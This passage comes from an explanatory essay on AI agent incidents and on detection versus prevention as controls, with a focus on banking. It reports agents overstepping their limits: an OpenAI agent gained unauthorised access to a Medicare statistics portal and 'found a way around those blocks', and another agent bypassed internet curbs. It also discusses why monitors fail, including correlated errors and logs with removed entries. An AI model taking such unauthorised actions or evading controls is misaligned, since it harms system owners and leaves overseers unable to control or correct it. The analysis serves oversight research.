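People therefore had more than six weeks of warning. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. In terms of the timing test, somebody detected the early trouble fairly quickly, but the company did not decide on a response that would have prevented the attack.

The other incident went unnoticed for much longer. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Government systems did not detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI says it found the breach in mid-August, while reviewing older activity because of the Hugging Face attack, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's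 agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

OpenAI then took almost four more weeks to tell the Australian government. It e-mailed a public inbox on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Officials reported the access to the country's cyber security centre on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

Two incidents are too few to reliably estimate how long detection takes, and people can only measure it for incidents they eventually discover. If the Hugging Face attack had not prompted a search, the Medicare access might have stayed hidden much longer. But detection should usually be faster in finance, at least when an agent's mistakes cost somebody money straight away, because a trading firm watches its money more closely than an AI company watched old test records, and customers complain when their payments disappear.

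The developers could still stop their own work. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic, a rival developer, announced a several-week pause in some riskier training. After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

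These pauses are good evidence that neither company had lost the power to stop, even though detection had been slow. They are weaker evidence that a bank could stop. A developer that stops training a future model loses time and perhaps its lead over competitors, but most customers can keep using the models they already have. The hypothetical bank would be switching off something its customers needed that day.

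### Whether anything can replace prevention

If people are slow to notice trouble, it seems better to make it impossible. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names, go further in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* and claim that nothing can replace prevention when harm is irreversible. For example, they would never give an agent permission to send a payment that nobody can recall, because detecting a bad payment afterwards or limiting the damage would not be enough.

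They prove this for a firm that limits its expected shortfall, which is the average loss in its worst cases. Say the firm looks at the worst 1 percent of an agent's tasks. Let *p* be the chance that a task ends in an irreversible disaster, and *θ* the least that such a disaster costs. If *p* is below 1 percent, the average loss in those worst cases is at least

*θ* × *p* / 0.01.

In the example, *θ* is $50,000 and *p* is about 0.59 percent, so the average loss is at least about $29,700, but the firm is willing to accept only $2,500. In the model, review and repair can remove every other loss but can't reduce this one, so the firm has to prevent the disaster.

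The result depends on the assumption that review never stops an irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this and say that if reviewers block some share of these actions, the minimum loss falls by the same share. In their simulation, the average loss in the worst cases was about $148,000. Reviewers who blocked 98.3 percent of disasters, large and small alike, would reduce it to $2,500 if the firm had no other losses. That is a very high standard for a tired human reviewer, but an automatic check on every payment might meet it.

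Prevention has to meet a similar standard, since the paper's solution requires the firm to prevent about 99 percent of the irreversible harm. The theorem therefore compares nearly perfect prevention with review that doesn't work at all. Real preventive controls can fail too. Asianet Newsable reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the Medicare agent "found a way around those blocks".

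Nagaraj and Lee reach the same conclusion about monitoring over time. If an agent causes an irreversible event *Λ* times a year on average, the chance of at least one in *T* years is

1 − *e*^(−*ΛT*).

If an event happens once every 20 years on average, the annual rate *Λ* is 0.05, and the chance of at least one event in ten years is about 39 percent. In the model, that chance is the same with one monitor or a thousand, and only removing the agent's ability to act lowers *Λ*.

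This version assumes that the harmful action takes no time, so nobody can interrupt it, and that nothing people do while the agent is running changes how often such actions happen. The Hugging Face attack fits the second assumption poorly, because people had signs of trouble weeks earlier. Metz and Stone report that OpenAI concluded some of those signs could have triggered an earlier response. Switching off an agent that has started to misbehave can prevent a disaster it would have caused later.

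The first assumption fails whenever there is a delay between starting an action and making it final. Nagaraj and Lee accept that a settlement delay or a confirmation step gives monitors a chance to intervene, but they count it as prevention because someone has to design it into the system beforehand. That use of the word is reasonable, though it makes their claim less dramatic, because detection can still work against an otherwise irreversible payment if the bank holds it for a day first.

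A delay also needs good monitoring, because it helps little if nobody spots the danger in time, as happened at Beanstalk.

Their argument about adding more monitors is stronger. Correlated errors don't fully average out, just as the orders of trading agents that share a model don't fully cancel out. Averaging five monitors with independent errors cuts the error variance to 20 percent of a single monitor's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60 percent, and even a thousand monitors could not get it below 50 percent. Five monitors that read the same log will all miss what someone has removed from it. A bank that checks one AI system with several others therefore gains much more if the checkers use different models and different data.

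Nagaraj and Lee stress that all the numbers in the monograph are illustrative, because nobody has good estimates of how often agents cause irreversible harm. But its practical advice is sound for an exchange or a payment system, where officials can list the actions they cannot undo and either forbid or slow them.

That advice is harder to apply to the invented bank's dependence, because there was no single irreversible action to forbid. The bank became dependent gradually, as checkers left and the number of payments grew, so replacing every checker who left would not have been enough. A more useful rule would have been to run the bank without the system one day a year, and to add staff or a simple fallback program before a day's shutdown cost more than a serious fault.
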